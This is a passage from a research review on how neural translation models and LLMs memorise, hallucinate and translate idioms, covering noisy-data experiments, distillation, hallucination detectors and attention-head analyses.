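The detector compares the new translation with the old one, not with the source. It would therefore flag a hallucination if the model switched from a memorised paraphrase to a correct translation that looked unrelated to it. This matters because some of the most memorised pairs were free translations. One target, for example, omitted the speaker label "frau" ("woman") and kept only her statement that they had insisted she was lying. Checking the 51 cases by hand would show how many translations were actually unrelated to the source.

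If most were, the amount of training data may explain why the two experiments produced conflicting results. A model trained on 48 million pairs can probably still translate well compositionally when something disrupts its recall of a memorised translation, while a model trained on 100,000 may not. The studies also defined memorisation differently and inserted different tokens. Running both tests on models trained on increasing amounts of the same data would separate these explanations.

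Cross-attention was also concentrated on fewer source tokens for memorised pairs than for random pairs. The last source token received an average weight of 0.35 for memorised pairs and 0.25 for random pairs. Attention to the end of the source also increases in hallucinations and paraphrased idioms, so this pattern alone is not enough to distinguish a useful memory from a harmful one.

### Faulty training pairs

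Models also hallucinate on ordinary sentences that nobody has altered. To find out why, Raunak and colleagues added about 21,000 mismatched pairs to the same training data, in four different arrangements. They then tested each German–English model on 21 sentences:

| Sources of the added pairs | Targets of the added pairs | Result on the 21 test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All different | All different | 7 hallucinations |
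| All different | The same 21, repeated | 9 hallucinations, of which 8 copied a training target |
| The same 21, repeated | All different | 16 outputs that repeat the same words over and over |
| The same 21, repeated | One fixed target for each source | All 21 stored targets reproduced exactly |

The added sources included the test sentences in the last two arrangements. In the first two, the model had not seen them, which makes the copied targets in the second row more striking. Given a new German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future, one model produced a sentence about a football player's victory, which it had learnt to produce for many unrelated sources.

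A model trained without the mismatched pairs produced no hallucinations on these sentences, so the added data caused them. The added data hardly changed BLEU on normal test sentences, which was 33.7 for the clean model and between 33.3 and 34.0 for the others. Repeated targets had a weaker effect from English into German, with only 2 hallucinations among the 21 sentences. With so few sentences, the differences between arrangements are more informative than the exact rates.

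Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, found that hallucinations often occur alongside deficiencies in the encoder, especially in its input vectors, and vulnerable cross-attention. Cross-attention also compensated for some of the encoder's errors. A low source share may therefore mean that the encoder gave the decoder little usable information, rather than that the decoder ignored good information.

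### Does a smaller model inherit its teacher's memory?

Developers often train a small, fast translation model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. In this method, called sequence-level knowledge distillation, the teacher's translations of the training sentences replace the original ones. The student never sees the original targets, so it might escape the teacher's memorised errors, but Raunak and colleagues had already found evidence that it might not. Even without added noise, the teacher's translations contained 120 likely hallucinations by their automatic estimate, compared with 41 in the original data. When the teacher had been trained with repeated mismatched targets, the figure rose to 688.

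*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* compares each student with a baseline of the same size that learnt from the original data. Dankers and Raunak trained the teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for five translation directions among English, German, Polish and French. The table gives the rates for English–German and the average difference between students and baselines across all five directions.

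| Measure | Teacher | Student | Baseline | Student against baseline, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original targets reproduced exactly | 12.75% | 11.12% | 10.65% | +3.4% |
| Extractive memorisation, as a share of reproduced targets | 0.875% | 0.627% | 0.356% | +57.0% |
| Detached hallucinations | 0.699% | 0.648% | 0.559% | +13.8% |
| Hallucinations that repeat the same words | 0.012% | 0.021% | 0.014% | +31.0% |

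The students memorised less than their teachers but more than the baselines, even though the teachers had passed on an average of only 18.4% of the original targets unchanged. The increases in the last column are relative, and most of the failures remain rare. The increase in the last failure listed varied widely between languages, and there was none from Polish into English. These rates of extractive memorisation count only targets that the model reproduced exactly, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier study by Raunak and Menezes.

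Students also memorised examples from the teacher's translations, which made up 59% of all their extractively memorised examples. One student, given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", completed the country's name and added the website name that followed it in the full sentence, which the teacher did not do.

Yet the students did not copy everything. On the worst training pairs, they produced better translations than both the teacher and the baseline, according to an automatic quality estimate. Pairs on which the teacher had high counterfactual memorisation were not especially common among those the students reproduced. Dankers and Raunak attribute this to the students' smaller size, since such pairs take more capacity to learn. A student may therefore lose useful exceptions along with bad ones. The study did not test idioms, so we don't know whether students still translate "kicked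 the bucket" correctly.

Two changes to the procedure reduced repetitive hallucinations in the students. When the teacher translated with beam search instead of the greedy decoding used in the main experiments, the rate in English–German students fell below the baseline's. Briefly training the teacher on 500,000 pairs that it could nearly reproduce and was confident about reduced repetitive hallucinations in the students by 59% on average and extractive memorisation by 24%, with almost no effect on BLEU. The reduction in memorisation varied greatly between languages. The study did not cover students that learn from an LLM's translations.

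### Can internal signals reveal a hallucination?

If hallucinations draw little on the source, a low source share should reveal them. The early evidence came from artificial cases, and *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) objects that forcing a random prefix on a decoder produces only pseudo-hallucinations. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) instead tested ALTI+ on hallucinations that a German–English transformer had produced on its own.

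The examples came from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), which used ten detection methods to pick out suspicious translations from a set of 1.8 million. Professional annotators labelled 3,415 of them and found 323 hallucinations and another 1,044 translations with less serious errors.

Dale and colleagues averaged the source share over all the words of a translation and compared this score with the average log-probability that the model assigned to its own output. They also compared it with three external methods: COMET-QE, which estimates quality without a reference translation; LaBSE, which compares the meanings of sentences in different languages; and a model trained on XNLI, used to check whether the source and the translation follow from each other. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a method rates a hallucination as more suspicious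 than a translation that is not one. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Method | Ranking score, all hallucinations | Ranking score, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9% | 98.7% | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Log-probability | 83.0% | 93.5% | 13.9% | 31.0% |
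| LaBSE | 91.7% | 98.5% | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 90.9% | 98.7% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2% | 66.1% | 14.2% | 6.0% |

The source share detected translations with no connection to the source about as well as the best external methods, and far better than log-probability. It was no better than log-probability at detecting hallucinations in general. A likely reason is that the share is averaged over the whole translation, so a few invented words hardly change it if the rest follows the source. Translations with less serious errors had much the same source shares as correct ones.

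These percentages would not hold in everyday use. Hallucinations make up nearly a tenth of this dataset but a tiny fraction of everyday translations, and most everyday translations are easier to recognise as harmless than the suspicious ones collected here.

The source share can also help repair a translation. Dale and colleagues had the model produce ten alternatives, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and kept the one with the highest source share. Three annotators judged the results for 200 sentences, chosen so that just over half of the original translations were hallucinations. The proportion of acceptable translations rose from 20% to 49%. Choosing by COMET-QE score instead raised it to 54%, and choosing by LaBSE raised it to 56%. All three methods cut hallucinations by a factor of about two and a half to three.

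For translations that were already correct, however, choosing by source share slightly lowered the average COMET score, from 0.27 to 0.25, whereas choosing by LaBSE raised it to 0.39. Choosing by source share might also favour a word-for-word rendering of an idiom over the right paraphrase, although Dale and colleagues did not test this.

### Telling a stored paraphrase from a hallucination

A correct paraphrase and a hallucination can look alike inside the model. When the decoder translates "out of the blue" into Dutch as "uit het niets", it may predict "niets" mostly from the two preceding words, as it would in the middle of a hallucination. But in the correct translation, the source sentence led the decoder to "uit", so a researcher who wants to tell the two apart should check the source share at the phrase's first word as well as its last.

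A score averaged over the whole sentence will probably distinguish a memorised idiom from a fully detached translation. Suppose a 20-word translation has a source share of 0.6 for every word except the three in the idiom, where it is 0.3. The average is still about 0.56, whereas in a fully detached translation the share would be low for nearly every word. Confusing the two is more likely with short sentences and with detectors that score each word separately.

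Changing the source is a more direct test. If "stierf" appears for "grandpa kicked the bucket" but not for "grandpa kicked the ball", the model used the whole idiom to retrieve the translation. If "stierf" appears for both, the first words were enough to trigger it, as with "ladies and CEOs". If the output has nothing to do with the source, however the researchers change it, the model is hallucinating. Raunak and Menezes already have the procedure for replacing words, so the test would only need a list of idioms and their usual translations.

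Automatic counts of hallucinations need a similar safeguard. Dankers and Raunak looked for detached hallucinations by finding translations that a model gives for many different source sentences. Two English sentences thanking someone for visiting a website can correctly share a German translation, so the researchers excluded translations that COMET-QE scored above 0.85. This works for paraphrases that COMET-QE scores highly. But if COMET-QE scores an idiom by its literal meaning, it may give a low score to "opa stierf" ("grandpa died"), a correct translation that the model uses for several English idioms about dying. That translation could then count as a hallucination.

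## Do large language models translate fixed phrases by the same mechanisms?

A large language model (LLM) usually has no separate encoder, so it could handle "kicked the bucket" quite differently from the models described so far. LLMs still translate some idioms word for word, as earlier systems did, but less often.

### How often are LLMs too literal?

In 2023, Raunak and colleagues found that early GPT models produced more non-literal translations of idioms than academic systems and other commercial ones. Dankers, who cites this result, also lists studies from 2023 and 2024 in which leading LLMs and translation systems still translated idioms too literally, in languages including German, Japanese, Arabic and Urdu.

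In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) annotated 900 translations by nine systems of Chinese idioms found in web, news, Wikipedia and social media text. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. The systems' errors included partial, missing and wrong translations as well as literal ones. If each system contributed 100 translations, the 28% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the best current models probably do better.

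This error rate is not comparable with the 76% to 82% of figurative idioms that dedicated models translated word for word in the MAGPIE experiment, because a word-for-word translation is sometimes correct and the languages were different.

In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), LLMs had to match an idiom with its counterpart in another language. The wrong options included literal translations, idioms that merely shared words with the original, and phrases from a related context. Overall, the models' most common mistake was choosing the literal translation, especially when the target language had few resources. When the target was Chinese, shared words misled the models more. Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 reason before it answered reduced both kinds of error, but for the smaller Qwen3-8B, literal translation remained the main problem even with reasoning. Because the test supplied the literal translations as options,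 it doesn't measure how often the models would write them themselves.

Automatic scores don't reliably measure how much LLMs have improved at translating idioms. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) describes LLMs as increasingly good at idioms but finds that most scoring systems still score literal translations higher. The test paired English sentences with a literal and an idiomatic translation in each of nine languages. Of eleven conventional metrics and ten LLM judges, only two sizes of the metric MetricX-24-Hybrid and the LLM Gemma-4-31B consistently gave the idiomatic translation the higher score. Older metrics and smaller LLMs were the most biased. An LLM could therefore get better at idioms while its score on a metric such as an older version of COMET fell. Yang and colleagues similarly found that existing metrics correlated weakly with human ratings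 of idiom translations, with correlations below 0.48.

### Knowing a meaning without using it

In April 2025, Dankers used GPT-4o mini to translate an English text into Dutch. The text contained "chickens came home to roost", an idiom about past misdeeds catching up with someone. The model produced "kippen kwamen thuis om te rusten", which means that chickens came home to rest. When Dankers then asked the model about the translation, its answer identified the mistake. She concludes that the model had memorised the correct meaning but did not produce it in the translation.

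She also found three other prompts that each produced a correct translation. One asked the model to translate literally where possible and figuratively where needed. Another asked it to identify any formulaic language before translating, and the third asked for a compositional translation except for figurative phrases. These results suggest that the model had stored the meaning and could use it in a translation, but did not reliably do so when given an ordinary request.

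This example covers only one sentence and one small model, and asking about a translation can itself hint that something is wrong with it. LLM output can also vary between attempts, so a fair comparison would run both the original and the new prompts many times. Still, the example is a reason to be cautious about tests of idiom knowledge, because a model that can define every idiom in a list may translate some of them word for word.

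In Dankers's example, the model composed a faulty translation until she changed the prompt. The exclamation-mark experiment by Raunak and Menezes showed the reverse, because the model often replaced a faulty memorised translation with a better one that it composed. In both cases the model could produce a better translation than the one it gave first.

### Heads for the target language and heads for translating

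An LLM can fail at translation by writing in the wrong language or by changing the meaning. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in each kind of failure. They tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on translation in both directions between English and ten languages, ranging from French to Wolof.

They showed the model five example translations, followed by a new source sentence. The prompt contained no instruction, so the model had to work out the task and the target language from the examples. The researchers then spoiled the examples in one of two ways:

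- To hide the target language, they replaced each example translation with a correct translation into some other language.
- To hide the task, they kept the right language but replaced each example translation with an unrelated sentence.

While the model processed a spoiled prompt, they replaced the output of one head with its average output for intact prompts. They then measured how much this helped the model predict the correct next token y:

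$$\Delta_l=\log p(y\mid \text{spoiled prompt, head } l \text{ restored})-\log p(y\mid \text{spoiled prompt})$$

If restoring a head raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.4, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4. If the probability doesn't change, Δ is 0.

Earlier studies of this kind mostly used single words, where one token can be the entire answer. A sentence has many tokens, so Lasnier and colleagues measured Δ at the position where predictions from the intact and spoiled prompts differed most. In larger models, measuring at the first token instead identified much the same heads.

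Only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same for all 20 directions. The researchers call those that restore the target language "language heads" and those that restore the task "translation heads", and describe the two sets as mostly separate. When they listed the top 5% of heads of each kind, 13% of the heads on at least one list were on both, so nearly a quarter of each list was also on the other. Two random lists of that size would share only about 5% of their heads, so the two functions are less separate than you would expect from their names.

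Switching off 1% of the heads had different effects depending on the direction of translation:

| Heads switched off | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the model mixes several languages in one sentence | Quality declines more gradually, and the output stays in English |
| Translation heads | Quality declines more gradually, and the model often repeats the source or translates it badly | Quality falls sharply, but the output stays in English |

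Switching off the same number of random heads did much less damage. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models write English by default because English dominates their training data, so they need the language heads mainly to write other languages.

The researchers also tried to make the model translate without examples or instructions. They gave it only a source sentence and added the average outputs of the selected heads to its hidden states. With about 1% of the heads of each kind, the translations were roughly as good as when the prompt asked for a translation and named the languages. With heads of only one kind, the translations were much worse.

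A vector taken from the translation heads for one language pair could also replace the one from another pair with little loss, except when one of the languages was Wolof, which the models handle poorly. The language vectors were more specific. When the researchers converted the vectors into the nearest words in the vocabulary, the language vector for French gave "French" and "Québec", and the one for Swahili gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation vectors gave a jumble of words in many scripts.

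Lasnier and colleagues describe the translation heads as responsible for preserving the sentence's meaning, but the steering result supports a narrower claim. The vector is an average over many prompts and is the same for every new sentence, so it can't contain the meaning of any of them. It must make the model restate whatever meaning it has extracted from the source. If the model interprets "chickens came home to roost" literally, the translation will be wrong even if these heads work perfectly.

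The same method could be useful for studying idioms, which Lasnier and colleagues did not analyse separately. Researchers could compare examples where the model translates an idiom correctly with examples where it translates one word for word, keeping the source and target languages the same. Any heads that restored the idiomatic translation might determine which kind of translation the model produces.

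### How an LLM recognises an idiom

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) examined how Gemma 2-2B, a small LLM with about two billion parameters, arrives at the figurative meanings of eight English idioms.

For each idiom, Gomes wrote one sentence containing it, one stating its meaning, and several that broke the idiom by replacing a word with a similar one. For example, "That was a piece of cake" means "That was easy", but "That was a slice of cake" does not. If the model processes the phrase as an idiom, its hidden state at "cake" should be closer to the state at "easy" for "piece of cake" than for "slice of cake". By layer 4, the cosine similarity was about 0.6 for the real idiom and below about 0.45 for the broken versions. Only the difference between these values matters, because even unrelated hidden states look similar in LLMs.

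Gomes then looked for a circuit, a set of connections in the network that is enough to produce this effect. The procedure goes through the connections between attention heads and hidden states, replacing the signal on each with the one from a broken idiom. For each connection it calculates

$$d=\cos(x_M,x_H)-\cos(x_M,x_{H'})$$

where x_M is the final state of the sentence that states the meaning, x_H is the idiom's state before the replacement, and x_H′ is its state afterwards. Suppose replacing a connection lowers the similarity from 0.60 to 0.58. The difference of 0.02 is larger than the threshold, which Gomes usually set between 0.004 and 0.008, so the connection stays in the circuit. Otherwise it keeps the replacement signal. Gomes repeated this with several broken versions of each idiom and merged the results.

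In most of the circuits, nearly all the important attention between words occurred in layers 0 to 2. In seven of the eight idioms, all of this attention was at the final word. This makes sense in an LLM that reads from left to right, because "a piece of" could continue in many ways until "cake" appears. The figurative meaning appeared in slightly later layers, 3 to 5.

Gomes calls the heads that were important for several idioms Idiom Heads. The clearest example, head 0 in layer 2, was important for six of the eight idioms. Replacing its contribution lowered the similarity by 0.09 for "missed the boat", the smallest drop of the six, and by 0.20 for "kicked the bucket", the largest. For "a piece of cake" and "rocket science", its effect was too small to report, and other heads were important instead.

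One head takes part in six idioms, but it seems to respond to particular pairs of words rather than to a property that all idioms share. Gomes compared the dot products of the head's query and key vectors for different pairs of words. The product was 72 for "bucket" and "kicked" and 70 for "boat" and "missed", but only 10 for "bucket" and "missed".

However, the match was not exact. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average product with "kicked" was still 66, but replacing "kicked" with "booted" or "punched" reduced it to 28. So "kicked the pail" would activate the head almost as strongly as the real idiom, and some other part of the network must keep the model from treating it as a phrase about death.

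Gomes also found that processing in earlier layers can make an idiom's words attend to each other more strongly in later layers, an effect called augmented reception. After the first layers, for example, "cake" is more receptive to "piece" than to "slice". Changing "the" to "a" in "kicked the bucket" affected how an Idiom Head at "bucket" attended to "kicked".

The sentences were very short, and none used the idiom's words literally, so the experiment shows how Gemma 2-2B distinguishes an idiom from similar wording, but not how it distinguishes idiomatic from literal uses of "kicked the bucket". Gomes acknowledges that the study covers only one model and that setting the thresholds requires some judgement.

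*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), by Oh, Huang and colleagues, came closer to testing the choice between meanings. They switched off attention heads at the idiom's tokens and measured how this changed the probabilities of the figurative and literal interpretations. They then ranked all the heads and selected 20 whose removal made the figurative interpretation less probable and the literal one more probable. According to Gomes, they used Llama 3.2 1B. We can't tell whether the two studies found the same heads, because head 0 in layer 2 of one model has no particular counterpart in another.

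An earlier study by Haviv and colleagues, *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2023), tested whether BERT and GPT-2 could supply an idiom's last word. Dankers reports that early layers quickly moved the right word up the ranking of candidates, and later layers then raised its probability. Compared with other predictions, the last word of a memorised idiom started lower in the ranking but ended with a much higher probability. Interfering with the feed-forward networks in the earliest layers suppressed recall, but doing so in later layers did not.

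Like Haviv and colleagues, Gomes points to the early layers, but the two studies examined different parts of the process. Gomes followed only the attention between tokens and deliberately left out what the feed-forward networks do to each token. Attention may bring "kicked" and "bucket" together, and the feed-forward networks may then supply the meaning. But completing "kick the" with "bucket" does not require knowing what the phrase means, so the two experiments may concern different memories.

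None of these three studies involved translation, but they suggest one reason why an LLM might encode an idiom's meaning and still translate it word for word. The figurative meaning is in the hidden state of the last word, "roost". The state of "chickens" can't contain it, because "roost" comes later. If the model starts its translation from "chickens", it will produce the Dutch counterpart, "kippen". It would have to start from "roost" to get the idiom's meaning.

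LLMs have heads that connect each word of a translation with its source word. Lasnier and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues that identified such heads and showed by ablation that they are important for translation. It is unknown whether these heads cause literal translations of idioms. If they do, weakening them should produce more idiomatic translations, though it might also damage the rest of the sentence.

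### From English idiom to shared meaning

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attention head that LLMs use to copy material from earlier in a text. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, so they can reproduce nonsense as easily as meaningful text. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the word as a whole.

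Disabling the concept heads made the models worse at translating single words, but they could still copy nonsense. With the token heads disabled, the models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The researchers also moved the output of concept heads from one prompt to another and found that it carried word meanings independent of language.

Literal and idiomatic translation would both need the concept heads, not just the token heads. Even translating "chickens" as "kippen" requires the word's meaning, because the Dutch word does not occur in the source. A literal translation of an idiom would use the concept heads once for each word, whereas an idiomatic translation would require the model to treat the whole idiom as one long word. This is plausible, since concept heads attend to the ends of words and Gomes found an idiom's meaning at its final word. However,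 the translation experiments used single words, not idioms.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives further evidence of meanings shared between languages. The researchers broke down the hidden states of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness, plus some specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

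Representations that languages share can still be closer to one language than to others. Lasnier and colleagues cite several studies in which LLMs seemed to convert other languages into internal representations close to English before solving a task.

Some parts of an LLM may still be specific to one language. In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) switched off attention heads one at a time in the last 12 layers of a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Aya 23. Each time, the model answered the same 500 questions in English and in Hindi, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. Some heads seemed to affect only one language, some both, and some neither. This is weak evidence, because with 500 questions a change of one or two percentage points could be chance, and testing 384 heads gave many opportunities for such changes.

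If LLMs do store meanings in a form that several languages share, they may be able to translate idioms by memorising their meanings rather than their translations. An encoder-decoder model trained only on sentence pairs has to learn from translated examples that "kicked the bucket" can become "stierf" ("died"). An LLM could learn from English text alone that the phrase means dying, and then express "died" in Dutch as it would in any other sentence. In Gomes's experiment, the state at "bucket" in "He kicked the bucket" did move closer to the state of "He died".

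This explanation fits the GPT-4o mini example, where the model could explain the idiom but did not use its meaning. If it is correct, an LLM should be able to translate an English idiom correctly into a language even if its training data never included the idiom alongside a translation into that language. Testing this would require an LLM with searchable training data.

### Can a head have a job?

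Two studies from 2026 give reasons to be careful about suggesting that each head has a fixed role, as names such as "Idiom Head" and "translation head" do.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, compares four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What researchers observe |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing the head damages the behaviour |
| Decodability | A probe can read relevant information from the head's output |
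| Reversal | Restoring the head's output in the same prompt repairs the damage |
| Transfer | Moving the head's output into another prompt makes the model perform the original task there |

Only transfer shows that the head's output contains something the model can use in a new context. Quirke tested heads in three LLMs with seven or eight billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, a head seemed important for adding and subtracting times. Restoring its output at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it.

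Quirke then moved this head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. Moving the output between questions that required the same operation raised the corresponding score by even more, 1.34, so the head had carried general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. Eight heads or groups of heads passed all the other tests, but none passed this one. Quirke warns that this does not prove that such instructions are absent, because the method might fail to detect them in this setting.

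By this standard, the evidence for Gomes's Idiom Heads is incomplete. Replacing their contributions weakens the figurative meaning, which is evidence that the heads are necessary for it. Gomes did not test whether inserting an Idiom Head's output from "kicked the bucket" into another sentence would add the idea of dying. Gomes also measured hidden states in the middle of the network, so the results don't show how much these heads affect what the model writes.

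The translation heads of Lasnier and colleagues do better, since their average outputs work in new sentences and even for other language pairs. But the steering experiment used prompts that did not specify a task, which makes transfer easier. In one of Quirke's control experiments, adding a vector known to represent a task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A stricter test of the language heads would be to ask an LLM for a French translation while steering it towards German.

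Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenge the idea that a task has a single circuit. They worked mainly with GPT-2 and a standard task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". After finding one small subnetwork that could do this by itself, they searched for another and penalised any overlap with the first. Both subnetworks chose the right name every time, although they had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96.

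When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, only 11 connections were common to all the subnetworks. They reduced these to a set of three that solved 86.7% of the examples by itself. Testing the three one at a time would have missed their importance, because removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

These results are relevant to Gomes's circuits, because Gomes found them with a modified version of ACDC, the procedure that Chen and colleagues tested. It removes connections one after another, so the order can affect the result. Suppose two heads carry the same information about "kicked". The procedure can remove whichever head it tests first, because the other still supplies that information, but it then has to keep the other. If the order is the same for every idiom, the procedure will keep the same head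 each time, and that head will look more special than it is.

Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits for the name task averaged 353 connections, but all of them shared only 174. Running Gomes's search in several random orders would show whether head 0 in layer 2 remains prominent. This is fairly likely because the head has a large effect on several idioms, but the smaller effects in the circuits are more doubtful.

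Lasnier and colleagues did not use ACDC, and they found similar heads when they varied the number of examples and the token position. Their results agreed only partly with those from other methods. In Llama 2, four of the five most important heads from an earlier study of single-word translation by Zhang and colleagues were language heads, but the most important of the five had almost no effect in the new experiment. Lasnier and colleagues also did not find the alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had found in a Qwen model, and they attribute this to the different aims of the two studies.

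The heads are still relevant. Chen and colleagues stress that the circuits researchers find do contribute to the model's behaviour, but they object to treating one circuit as the only mechanism for a task when the same model may contain many others.

### Comparing LLMs with encoder-decoder models

The closest parallel between the two kinds of model is in their mistakes. There is less evidence that they also process idioms in the same way:

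| Finding in encoder-decoder models | Closest evidence from LLMs | Is there a parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| They often translate figurative idioms word for word | Literal translations by several LLMs | Shown, but the rates are not comparable |
| The words of a figurative idiom attend more strongly to each other | Attention between an idiom's words in Gemma 2-2B | Shown for reading English in one LLM, but not during translation |
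| Idioms begin to stand out in the lowest layers | Early processing in Gemma 2-2B, GPT-2 and BERT | Suggested |
| Removing information from the idiom's hidden states makes some translations literal | Switching off some heads makes the literal interpretation more probable | Suggested |
| The decoder attends less to the idiom's noun when it writes a paraphrase | None of these studies tested it | Unknown |
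| Literal translations come before idiomatic ones during training | None of these studies tested it | Unknown |

Even the attention results are less alike than they seem. Dankers and colleagues compared figurative and literal uses of idioms, whereas Gomes compared idioms with broken versions of them. An attention head that only recognises common word pairs could explain Gomes's result, but not a difference between two uses of the same words.

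Comparing layer numbers across these models can also be misleading, because the encoders have six layers and Gemma 2-2B has 26. In the encoders, the hidden states of paraphrased idioms differed most from those of literal ones in how they changed between layers three and five, in the upper half of the encoder. Gomes found that figurative meaning emerged in Gemma at nearly the same layer numbers, but those layers are near the bottom of the model.

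Idioms seem to involve many layers in encoder-decoder models, while Lasnier and colleagues found that a few attention heads have a large effect on translation in LLMs. These findings are compatible, because a few heads might start the translation while the meanings of thousands of idioms are spread across the rest of the network.

The decoder's behaviour is the hardest part to compare because an LLM has no cross-attention. Researchers could instead measure how strongly each translated token attends to the source sentence earlier in the prompt, but they would need to compare idioms with other difficult phrases. Dankers reports that Lim and colleagues (2024) found more cross-attention to the end-of-sentence token for translated segments that were harder to produce, whether or not they were idioms. If an LLM also drew less on the source when translating idioms, the reason might be their difficulty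 rather than retrieval of a stored phrase.

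## Have these findings helped to make translations of idioms better?

Findings about attention and hidden states have done little to improve idiom translation so far. The methods that have measurably improved it give the model more examples of idioms, more text to learn from, or the idiom's meaning in the prompt. These methods did not come from research on models' internals, but that research helps to explain why some of them work.

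### Treating an idiom as one word

The encoder groups the words of an idiom more strongly when the model paraphrases it, so helping the encoder to form the group might produce more paraphrases. Zaninello and Birch tried something similar in 2020, two years before Dankers and colleagues published these attention results. They encoded fixed phrases as units, so that the model could learn a translation for the whole phrase as it does for a word. Baziotis, Mathur and Hasler (2022), in *Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation*, describe one version, which puts special tokens around the phrase in the source sentence. These tokens mark where "kicked the bucket" begins and ends, which the encoder would otherwise have to work out through self-attention.

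Fadaee and colleagues used a simpler signal in *Examining the Tip of the Iceberg* (2018). They put one special token at the start of every source sentence that contains an idiom. The token indicates that there is an idiom but not where it is.

Both methods are consistent with the attention results, but neither tests them. To test them, researchers would have to compare self-attention with and without the markers, and check whether the translations that improve are those in which the grouping became stronger. Both methods also need a way to identify idioms first. A program that only matches words would mark "kicked the bucket" in both the literal sentence about the man on the pavement and the idiomatic one about grandpa.

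### Are the attention patterns specific to idioms?

A remedy based on attention would make sense only if the patterns are related to idioms. In *Predicting Human Translation Difficulty with Neural Machine Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2023) tested whether similar patterns predict how hard people find any piece of text to translate. They used eye-tracking and keystroke records from 312 translators working on 13 language pairs, which show how long each person spent reading a word or segment and typing its translation. They ran the same texts through a small version of NLLB-200 and averaged its attention weights over all heads and layers. They reasoned that people find paraphrasing harder than literal translation, so attention patterns that accompany paraphrases might also appear wherever translators slow down.

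This was partly true. Source words that took longer to read attended less to their context and more to the end-of-sentence token. When translators took longer to produce part of the translation, the decoder's cross-attention to that token was also slightly higher. Both patterns match those of paraphrased idioms.

However, attention was a weaker predictor than surprisal, which measures how unlikely the model finds a stretch of the translation:

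$$s=-\sum_{j}\log P(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The surprisal of that stretch is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Surprisal was the best single predictor of how long a translation took to produce. Cross-attention to the end-of-sentence token improved the prediction slightly when Lim and colleagues combined all the language pairs, but the attention results for individual pairs were inconsistent.

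The studies differed on one result, as Lim and colleagues found that difficult source words received more cross-attention from the translation, whereas Dankers and colleagues found that an idiom's noun received less when the model paraphrased the idiom. However, Lim and colleagues added up the attention from the whole translation, while Dankers and colleagues counted only the attention from the word matched to the noun.

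Lim and colleagues say their results support the claim that paraphrases draw more attention to the end-of-sentence token and take longer to produce. But they did not separate paraphrases from literal translations, so a more cautious reading is that difficult text in general shows some of these patterns. Even ordinary nouns and adjectives put more attention on the end-of-sentence token and less on their context than function words did.

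Comparing figurative and literal uses of the same idiom does not remove this problem, because the figurative use is probably harder to translate. A better control would match each idiom with an ordinary phrase of equal surprisal. Until someone does this, a method that tries to improve translations by reproducing the attention pattern might reproduce only an effect of translation difficulty.

### More practice with idioms

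Because idioms are rare, Liu, Chaudhary and Neubig (2023) tested in *Crossing the Threshold* how often a model must see an exception to learn it. They first built an artificial language in which a model translates each number by adding 10, so 0 becomes 10 and 1 becomes 11. The only exception was "0 1", which becomes "12" instead of "10 11". The smallest of their three transformers got the exception wrong nearly every time until about 10% of the training sentences contained it, and then got it right nearly every time. The change was more gradual in the larger models. The models needed fewer examples when a special token always preceded the exception.

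Liu and colleagues had not expected larger models to do worse on the exception. They suggest that such a regular language may encourage models to apply the rule everywhere. The language also differs from real ones, in which no idiom occurs in 10% of sentences.

They then tried two remedies on a pretrained model with 360 million parameters, which they trained to translate film and television subtitles from French, Finnish and Japanese into English. The first gives extra weight to training sentences that contain a phrase from a list of idioms:

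$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \alpha^{\,[x_i\in A]}\;\ell_i$$

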